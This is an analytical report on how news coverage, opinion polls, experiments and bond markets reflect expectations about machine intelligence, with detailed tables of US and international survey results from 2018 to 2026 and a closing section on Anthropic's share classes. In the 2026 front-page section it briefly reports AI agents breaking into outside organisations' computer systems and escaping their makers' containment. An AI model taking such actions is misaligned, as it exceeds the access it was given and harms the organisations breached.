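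The Columbia Journalism Review explained in *Q&A* (2023) that the organisers kept the statement on AI extinction risk to 22 words because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) instead emphasised unity, with the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and a description of the signatories as a "historic coalition of AI experts". Some reporters adopted this framing. One headline from that day, preserved in AllSides' *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), does not mention that other experts disagreed.

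Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that he presented a divided field as united. Experts disagreed about whether AGI would be a disaster or a blessing, and about whether AI was on course to transform society at all. Fisher and Severini think the second disagreement is more basic and gets less attention, and they doubt that technical knowledge can settle it. Hinton, who describes himself as "mildly depressed", has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists largely to temperament.

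The phrase "experts say" was accurate in that many experts had said it. Some coverage also indicated who they were, such as the Guardian's, which mentioned both executives and academics. Measuring how misleading the reporting was overall would require counting the articles that quoted a dissenter. Ryazanov and colleagues' data end on 31 May, one day after the statement, so the rise in warnings they found came almost entirely before it.

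The statement also included no date, so a reader who trusted it completely could still have thought the danger was fifty years away.

### The swing of 2025

In early 2025 newspapers gave readers much more definite dates. Altman and Amodei were both describing AGI as close, and in March the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Within a week the New Yorker ran Cal Newport's "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" By autumn, articles about a possible investment bubble were common.

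In 2025 a reader could see coverage of AI go from optimism to doubt between spring and late summer, a shift the field had been through more slowly before. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT promised that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved "within a generation", but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Fast and Horvitz found that worry in the New York Times about slow progress peaked in 1988, when the AI industry was shrinking after failing to deliver on its promises.

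The change was not complete, though. In December 2025 Donovan was still complaining that people treated superintelligence as "almost imminent, possibly even mere months away". Articles about a bubble also contradict articles about AGI less directly than they seem to, because a technology can work even if the companies selling it are overpriced. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways kept running. Someone who reads that AI companies are overpriced may still easily conclude that AI doesn't work.

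These examples can't show how large the swing was. Neither can the two studies by Allaham and colleagues, because the articles they analysed stop in October 2024. Measuring it properly would mean recording, for each month, how many articles gave a date for AGI, whose date it was and whether anyone in the article disputed it.

### Front-page news in 2026

Between July and November 2026, AI made the front pages because of events that had already happened. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. A researcher's resignation and AI companies' calls for slower development also made headlines.

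Readers could draw different conclusions from each of these stories about how soon machine intelligence will arrive. A break-in shows that an AI system can do one difficult thing and that its makers failed to contain it, but an agent that can get into a company's network may still be unable to run its accounts department. A resignation shows that someone close to the work is worried enough to give up a job. The companies' calls for a slower pace bear most directly on timing, since there would be no need to slow a technology that was not advancing. But the companies were also selling the product, and a reader who shares O'Sullivan's suspicions could take the calls as more advertising.

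In their headlines about METR's latest figures, Faisal promised "a Week's Worth of Human Work", while Newsroom America limited the gains to tasks with checkable answers. Someone who saw only Faisal's headline would probably think machine intelligence was much closer than someone who saw only Newsroom America's.

### What readers could have learned

Newspapers sometimes mentioned timing when they wrote about existential risk. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) found about 200 British newspaper articles that used the phrase "existential risk" together with AI between 2007 and June 2023. In August 2017 the Guardian reported that some people thought AI's destructive potential vast, but that it was also thought to be "distant". In June 2023 many papers reported a warning from an adviser to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI could within two years become powerful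 enough to kill many people. Two examples are too few to show a trend, and 200 articles in sixteen years is only about one a month across the British press. Nerlich's search would also have missed articles that used the word "extinction" instead.

Her articles first quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, then Musk, and later Hinton and Altman, all of whom took the prospect of machine intelligence seriously. But Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that public and policy discussions often treated AGI as a science-fiction dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' engineers were pursuing it in earnest.

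Some journalists asked who should decide the course of AI. In September 2023, Vox pointed out that public debate was almost entirely about how to control a superhuman machine and rarely about whether anyone wanted one. It quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wondering how much permission developers need from society before "irrevocably changing society".

It is hard to tell how much of this readers absorbed. Surveys before and after a news item can measure its immediate effect. *AI x-risk in the news* describes a study of this kind, but it mainly measured awareness of human extinction, not when people expected machine intelligence. Fast and Horvitz used newspaper coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, so their results cannot show that one influenced the other. A better test would follow the same people for a year, recording what they read and when they expect machine intelligence.

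In Dupont and colleagues' 2024 report, a large minority of Americans had not heard of the companies' plan to build a superintelligence, a year after the extinction statement and the surge in coverage. This is the best clue to how the coverage affected public expectations. It is very unlikely to have led these people either to expect a superintelligence soon or to dismiss the prospect.

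## How public opinion moved between 1963 and late 2026

In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed Americans across the country about computers, which few of them had ever used. In his results, published in 1970, he reported two separate attitudes. One was that the computer is a beneficial tool for science and industry. The other was that it is an awesome thinking machine, able to do by itself what only human minds had done before. The attitudes were independent, in that how strongly someone held one barely predicted how strongly they held the other.

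Later researchers again found that people saw computers as useful tools, but the negative views differed. Around 1980, many Australians worried that computers would take jobs, dehumanise life and control people. In 1982, accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and doctors in Baltimore mainly complained that computers were cold and impersonal. These studies used different questions, so they don't show whether opinion was shifting, but they do show why a single score for or against AI can mislead. In the October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH.

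Polls from the late 2010s mostly found people in favour of AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. In the paper's own survey of 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, the most common view was that AI could turn out well or badly for society, depending on what happens. Support for controls was already high before the recent alarm. In GovAI's 2018 survey, 82% of Americans wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed.

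### The jump of 2023

To follow opinion over time, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same words. Pew Research Center has asked random samples of Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full record.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
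|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew had worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but it used the same wording before and after the jump. The December survey took place only two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the extinction statement came out shortly before the next survey. The timing suggests that one or both mattered, though it can't show which. The total barely changed over the next three years, even though the systems improved enormously.

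Overall concern stayed level, but it rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Sampling error is larger for a single age group than for the whole sample, but both trends have been steady since 2024.

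Hearing more about AI doesn't fully explain the worry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. In 2025, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, yet the older group was more worried by nine points.

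The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and from 61% to 73% among those under 30. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People who distrust both may want somebody to restrain the companies but not know who could.

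### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans in September 2026, while leaders of AI companies were calling for a slower pace. The table gives four of the main results. The AP-NORC and ABC/Post/Ipsos polls used randomly recruited panels.

| Poll | Dates | Adults | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Whether to pause AI development or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
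| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Bad 57%, good 42% |

There is little evidence that the summer's break-ins and the September warnings turned people against AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll rated AI's impact on society as negative. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March 2026. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin for the change between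 the two polls is about four points (3 × √2), so chance alone could have produced the rise.

The share who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed either. Gottfried and colleagues put it at 63% in February, before any of these events. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported AP-NORC's September figure of 64%. The comparison is imperfect because 16% of the February sample chose "not sure", while AP-NORC offered three answers and almost everyone chose one of them. Excluding the unsure, the February figure would be 75% (63 out of 84). If they had all said "about right" when pressed, it would have stayed at 63%. There was no clear rise by September in either case.

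Most people wanted AI to develop more slowly, but few wanted to stop it completely, according to a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted for CBS from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the US, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. These results are compatible because CBS let people support both goals and Reuters/Ipsos made them choose, so people who wanted the US to lead could still consider safety more important.

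Estimates of how many Americans fear for human survival varied even more:

- Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". According to Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% together.
- In the Politico poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze News' report on the poll (2026). That makes 63% with the moderate group and 37% without it.
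- In the October ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty could sensibly tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned and tell ABC's pollsters that the risk was not high. Roser reasonably takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but it would be wrong to conclude that most of them expect a catastrophe.

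Democrats and Republicans differ more about the pace of AI than about human control of it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but similar shares of both wanted the government to make human control a priority. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

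### Why most comparisons with earlier years fail

The lower support for slowing AI in 2026 than in 2023 does not show that Americans lost interest in slowing it, because the surveys asked different questions. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI down. In the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it would be good. People's tendency to agree with survey questions probably inflated the AIMS figure. Reuters/Ipsos let people call a slowdown good or bad, and about a third did neither.

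Other tempting comparisons fail for similar reasons:

| Apparent change among Americans | Why it may not be real |
|---|---|
| Positive about AI: 76% in 2018, 9% in 2026 | Gallup's first figure is about people's own lives. In its 2026 question, people could choose a middle answer. |
| Against building superintelligence: 63% in 2023, 82% in 2026 | The first question was about regulation to prevent it altogether. The second was about not building it until companies can show control. |

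Both figures in the second row come from polls for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reported the earlier poll, in which YouGov questioned 1,118 people in September 2023. In it, 67% also wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. This is good evidence that many Americans would have accepted limits on AI before the worst news of 2026. The two polls can't show how much support has grown since, because the institute changed both its wording and its supplier of respondents.

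### How sponsors and wording move the results

The AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, told Vox in 2023 that letting technologists set society's direction was in one important way "extremely undemocratic". For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute questioned 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel on 10 and 11 June 2026. It tested several wordings and published the results, so readers who suspect it of writing questions to prove Colson's point can check.

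The voters compared a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves it safe, with two alternatives. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) therefore seem to prefer a ban to no regulation but not to standards. A campaign that quoted only the 63% would greatly exaggerate the demand for a ban.

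Support for a local ban on data centres also depended on the alternative. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when it was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements. Both questions described the ban in the same words.

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. Three agree-or-disagree questions produced even higher figures. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People's tendency to agree with statements in surveys probably raised all three figures. The off-switch question also included no cost or mechanism, so people had little obvious reason to disagree.

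The institute's results for young people also look odd. It found 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, against 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey of the same month, the shares were 55% for adults under 30 and 59% for the oldest group. In the October ABC poll, under-30s were the most likely to call AI bad for society. The institute asked different questions and interviewed only likely voters. But Pew had earlier found that bogus answers in opt-in samples were especially common among people under 30, and such answers may have skewed the institute's results. In defense of its method, the institute notes that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the comparison would miss any error that the two share.

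Wording also matters in surveys by sponsors who don't favour restriction. In a survey that Ipsos ran with Google, people in 21 countries chose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation. According to Stanford HAI, 58% chose innovation overall, as did 53% of Americans. The AI Policy Institute's question about standards mentioned bioweapons and AI that escapes human control. Neither survey misreported its answers, but most people in each chose the option that the wording made more appealing. Google's question made regulation sound like a benefit to established industries, while the institute's made it sound like protection from mass killing.

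A headline can also combine different positions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, announced in October 2025 that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The first group might welcome it after good test results, but the second would still object.

University researchers surveyed all fifty states in 2025 with "not sure" as a possible answer, and got a less dramatic result. They asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. No answer had a majority nationally, with 41% saying not far enough, 27% too far and about a third not sure. In every state, more people said not far enough than too far.

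Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that used random samples, to see which results held despite these differences. The share of people who were positive about AI ranged from 9%, where people could choose a middle answer, to 42% in the ABC poll, where almost everyone picked a side. The safest single statement about American opinion of AI in 2026 is that more people were negative than positive, which was true in all five surveys.

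### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it. Ipsos has the longest international record, having asked people whether they agree with the same statements every year since 2022. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The figures below, which Stanford HAI collected, are the shares who agreed.

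| Statement about products and services using AI | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |

Nervousness jumped by 13 points between the first two surveys and then levelled off, much as it did in Pew's American series. The set of countries changed from year to year, which could explain part of the jump, but probably not why both series show the same pattern. Belief in AI's benefits meanwhile kept growing. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, though both countries remained less optimistic than much of Asia. More people saw AI as a useful tool without becoming calmer about it, which is consistent with Lee's findings.

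In 2025, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of them were nervous about it. More than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People in these countries also tended to trust their governments to regulate it responsibly. This trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%. Views varied within Asia, though, with trust at only 32% in Japan. In India, nervousness about AI rose 14 points in a year.

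Some of the enthusiasm may come from the samples. Kelley and colleagues warned that online panels in poorer countries overrepresent city dwellers, and that respondents in India are known to give answers they think will please. Neither problem explains the enthusiasm in Singapore, which is rich and almost entirely online. Trust in government is a more likely reason. A Singaporean who expects officials to keep AI companies under control has less to fear from rapid change, and less reason to demand a say, than an American who trusts neither party.

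The survey's answers from Asia also show that people can expect AI to transform their lives soon without being especially worried. This suggests that early expectations do not naturally lead to alarm, although expecting a large change in daily life is a much weaker prediction than expecting machine intelligence.

### Whether worry rose while expected dates stayed put

Americans' worry about AI rose most between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, but no repeated survey question about when people expect machine intelligence covers those months. GovAI asked Americans for dates in 2017 and 2018, and Public First did so in 2023 and 2024. It is therefore unclear whether expected dates moved sharply, or at all, when ChatGPT appeared.

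Expectations of near-term AI and worry about it both barely changed from 2023 to 2024. The share of people expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s fell by one point in Public First's polling, and the share who were concerned fell by one point in Pew's. Both expectations and worry may have risen slightly in late summer 2026. The share expecting a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030 was five points higher in September than in the survey published in August, and the share of negative responses in the Reuters/Ipsos poll rose by three points. There is therefore no good evidence that worry rose while expected dates stayed the same.

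It is clearer that people can worry about AI without expecting machine intelligence. Pew asks about AI in daily life, where much of what troubles people is already happening or needs no great advance. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Someone who fears that a chatbot will leak their medical records has a reason to want stricter rules now, even if they have never wondered when a machine could do their job.

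## Whether expecting machine intelligence sooner changes what people want and do

The argument about disbelief holds only if expecting machine intelligence sooner leads people to want more control over it and act to get it, not just to worry about it. Ordinary surveys can't isolate the effect of timing, so Anil Menon, a political scientist at UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, ran an experiment that randomly assigned people different dates for its arrival.

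### Telling people a date

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year this "transformative AI" would arrive. The fourth group, the control, saw no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job losses, and said which policies they supported.

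According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read about transformative AI, they found more worry about unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in the policies people wanted.

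Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. For example, a teacher who reads in March 2024 that AI could replace her by 2026 may stop believing the experts.

They had reason to expect the opposite result. Construal level theory, an influential idea in psychology, holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so an early date should make a danger feel more real. But the theory now looks doubtful. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated four of its classic tests in many laboratories. Distance in time had shifted people's thinking by 0.92 standard deviations in the original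 study, a large effect, but it did so by at most 0.16 in the repeat, and possibly by almost nothing.

The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would be about six percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/610)).

A bigger difficulty is that the texts barely changed people's expectations of when job losses would happen. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Their study is therefore good evidence that a short text with a date in it won't change demands, but poor evidence about what people would want if they came to expect machine intelligence soon. Suppose a text makes people expect automation one year sooner on average and raises support for limits by two points, too little for the study to detect. If support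 rose in proportion, people who came to expect automation ten years sooner would be twenty points more supportive. These figures are invented, but the published result can't rule them out.

The 2030 date may not have surprised some readers, since the typical American in GovAI's 2018 survey already thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to arrive by 2028.

The main policies were also about jobs. A voter could reject a basic income and still want inspectors inside the AI companies, which is closer to the kind of public influence over AI that the argument about disbelief concerns. And each person read one text and answered one survey, so the results don't show how people might change after years of hearing the same forecast from neighbours, employers and newsreaders.

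### Willingness to sign, and signatures

Wanting a policy takes less effort than asking for it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both what policies people wanted and whether they asked for them. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and published the results in March 2026. The survey tested political messages about AI and automation, but did not give anyone a date for the arrival of machine intelligence.

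In the control group, which read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But the group knew little about how AI worked. Asked whether chatbots rely on prediction techniques, fixed rules or a copy of the human brain, only 24% correctly chose prediction techniques.

The other participants read a statement by a fictional politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician forecast new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined elements of both. Everyone could then choose one of three matching petitions on Change.org, or none. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

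| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people want more from politicians but didn't make them more willing to sign. The balanced statement also increased demand for action, but it made people less willing to take part. One possible reason is that every statement ended with a promise of new policies, so some readers may have felt that someone was already dealing with the problem, like the students who sat in the smoke. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pessimistic politician made a promise too.

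Across all the groups, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did. The gap slightly overstates how insincere people were, because the polling company required the link to be on the survey's last screen, well after the question. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% of the American population would still be 6.8 million signatures. But most people don't come across a petition the way their participants did, one click away and after a whole survey about AI.

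Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers think this moderation helps explain why parties avoid the subject, since parties look for issues that divide voters. They could not match the signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so the effects in the table concern only what people said they would do.

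About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again, and the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies they wanted. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues.

An experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), which Battiston and colleagues describe, had more success in changing what people wanted. It showed workers videos of a language model performing the task they did most often in their own jobs. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, though not for ordinary redistribution. An accountant who watches a program reconcile accounts learns something about her own work but nothing about when AI will match people at everything. This suggests that showing people what AI can do in their jobs may change their policy preferences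 more than telling them when to expect machine intelligence.

### How much AI weighs with voters

Every month Gallup asks a random sample of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In July 2026, 28% of the 1,200 adults interviewed by telephone named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Less than half a percent, or about three people, gave an answer that fell under "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. That category reached 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and rounded to zero in the other months of 2026 through July.

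Gallup may have counted some concern about AI in other categories. An answer that robots are taking all the work could be put under "Unemployment/Jobs", but that category had only 1% of answers in July. Gallup also finished its interviews on 19 July, before most of the summer's news about AI agents breaking into computer systems.

An issue that scores low on this question can still lose politicians votes. In the same survey gun control also rounded to zero and nobody named Social Security, the state pension, yet few members of Congress would expect to cut pensions without losing votes. Pensioners would notice a smaller cheque at once and have large organisations to complain on their behalf, whereas hardly any voters would notice if Congress dropped a rule on testing AI models.

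As the November 2026 midterm elections approached, voters were still mostly thinking about issues other than AI. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) reports a July Pew survey in which most voters wanted to hear candidates talk about economic issues, specifically prices and affordability. Five days before the vote, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

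Congressional staff had not expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living came up in 93% of answers, and AI or data centres in 6%, with little difference between the parties. A legislator whose advisers think AI won't decide votes has little reason to spend time on it, whatever voters tell pollsters when asked about AI directly.

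Meanwhile, the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%, Saad (2026) reported in September in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The political scientist Andy Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that the real political backlash to AI has not started yet. If it starts when people lose their jobs, AI could become a major issue without anyone changing their mind about when machine intelligence will arrive.

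None of these polls compares people who expect machine intelligence soon with people who expect it late, so they can't show whether disbelief keeps AI low among voters' priorities. They do show that the concern now common among Americans is not enough to move it up.

### The interest-rate test

Economists often trust what people do with their money more than what they tell a pollster. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect what is known.) Their reasoning follows from a standard formula in economics:

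r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the rate at which people expect their consumption to grow. Rho (ρ) measures how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they might not live to see it. Theta (θ) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose a woman expects AI to make her several times richer in fifteen years. Saving now would mean giving up money while she is relatively poor to have more when she is rich. She would rather borrow, and if most people did too, borrowers would have to offer much higher interest to find lenders. If she instead expects AI to kill everyone, she has no reason to save either. The figures below are invented.

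| What people expect | ρ | θ | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| AI raises growth to 10% a year | 1% | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth, with a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 6% | 1 | 2% | 8% |

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

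But an investor can take the prospect seriously without demanding anything close to 11%. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that within thirty years money will be useless to her, because she is either dead or has everything she could want. A bond that repays her in thirty years is then worth half as much to her, which adds only about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly rate she demands (ln 2 ÷ 30). Low rates are therefore much stronger evidence against near-certainty of early arrival than against a moderate chance of it.

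Economists also disagree about what AI's early arrival would do to interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Someone who expects AI to make today's goods cheaper has little reason to save, but someone who expects it to produce a treatment that adds twenty healthy years might save hard to afford it. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) supposes that AI will take over work and that the people who are richest when it arrives will control most of it. In his model, competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise.

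### What bonds did when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked instead at how yields on US government bonds changed around the release of new AI models. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

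On average, yields fell. At some maturities (the time until the government repays the bond) they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect AGI sooner. The pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

The simple formula implies the opposite for investors who expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with θ at 2, the average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. It seems odd that evidence of faster AI progress would do either.

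They discuss several other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the more cautious households that buy safe bonds expect to be worse off.
- The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, which increases the demand for bonds.
- AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Howard Kung and James Paron, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that falling yields need not mean pessimism about growth.

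Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separated open models, which anyone can download, from closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open ones. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves.

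Andrews and Farboodi reasonably conclude that investors as a group take transformative AI seriously. The price of thirty-year government bonds changes when new chatbots are released, which should not happen if investors thought transformative AI was a fantasy. But the direction of the change is so hard to interpret that nobody can infer from it when investors expect transformative AI to arrive.

Bond prices also don't reveal much about what ordinary people think, because a pension fund with billions to invest can move them and a cleaner with no savings can't. Most people also couldn't act on the formula if they wanted to. A nurse who expects AI to make her rich by 2040 can't borrow against that expectation, because no bank would accept it as security. If she expects AI to take her job, she will probably save more, which pushes interest rates down. Belief in early arrival could therefore push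 rates up or down, depending on whether people expect to gain or lose from it.

### Whether earlier dates would be enough

Persuading people that machine intelligence will arrive sooner would probably not, by itself, make many more of them demand control over it. Nearly two-thirds of Battiston and colleagues' control group, which read no message, wanted politicians to act, so a lack of demand is not the main obstacle. Far fewer people are willing to take action themselves, and no experiment has yet shown that expecting machine intelligence sooner makes more of them willing.

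The evidence doesn't support O'Sullivan's fear of learned helplessness either, at least in the short run. If hearing that AI was imminent made people fatalistic, support for limits on automation should have fallen among those who read the earliest dates, but Menon and Zhang reported no effect on policy preferences.

People who really come to expect machine intelligence sooner could still change their demands substantially. To find out, researchers would have to use something more persuasive than a paragraph, perhaps several weeks of working with the best AI systems, and check that it made people expect machine intelligence sooner. They would then have to ask about control of the AI companies as well as jobs, and count, six months later, how many people had written to a legislator.

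## Who controls the companies and their money

In the invented example of investors who believed in machine intelligence early, the first buyers still held half the votes after much larger investments followed. Anthropic's early investors don't have that much voting power. When its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven founders held a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. Everyone else together owns about seven-eighths of the company but can't outvote the founders on those questions.

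Choosing directors, winning shareholder votes and paying for computers are separate powers, and the people who hold them have sometimes fought each other. People who make the argument about disbelief usually overlook this and treat investors and developers as a single group.

### Votes and boards

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, and employees get Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters. The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares the company sells. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose four of the seven directors.

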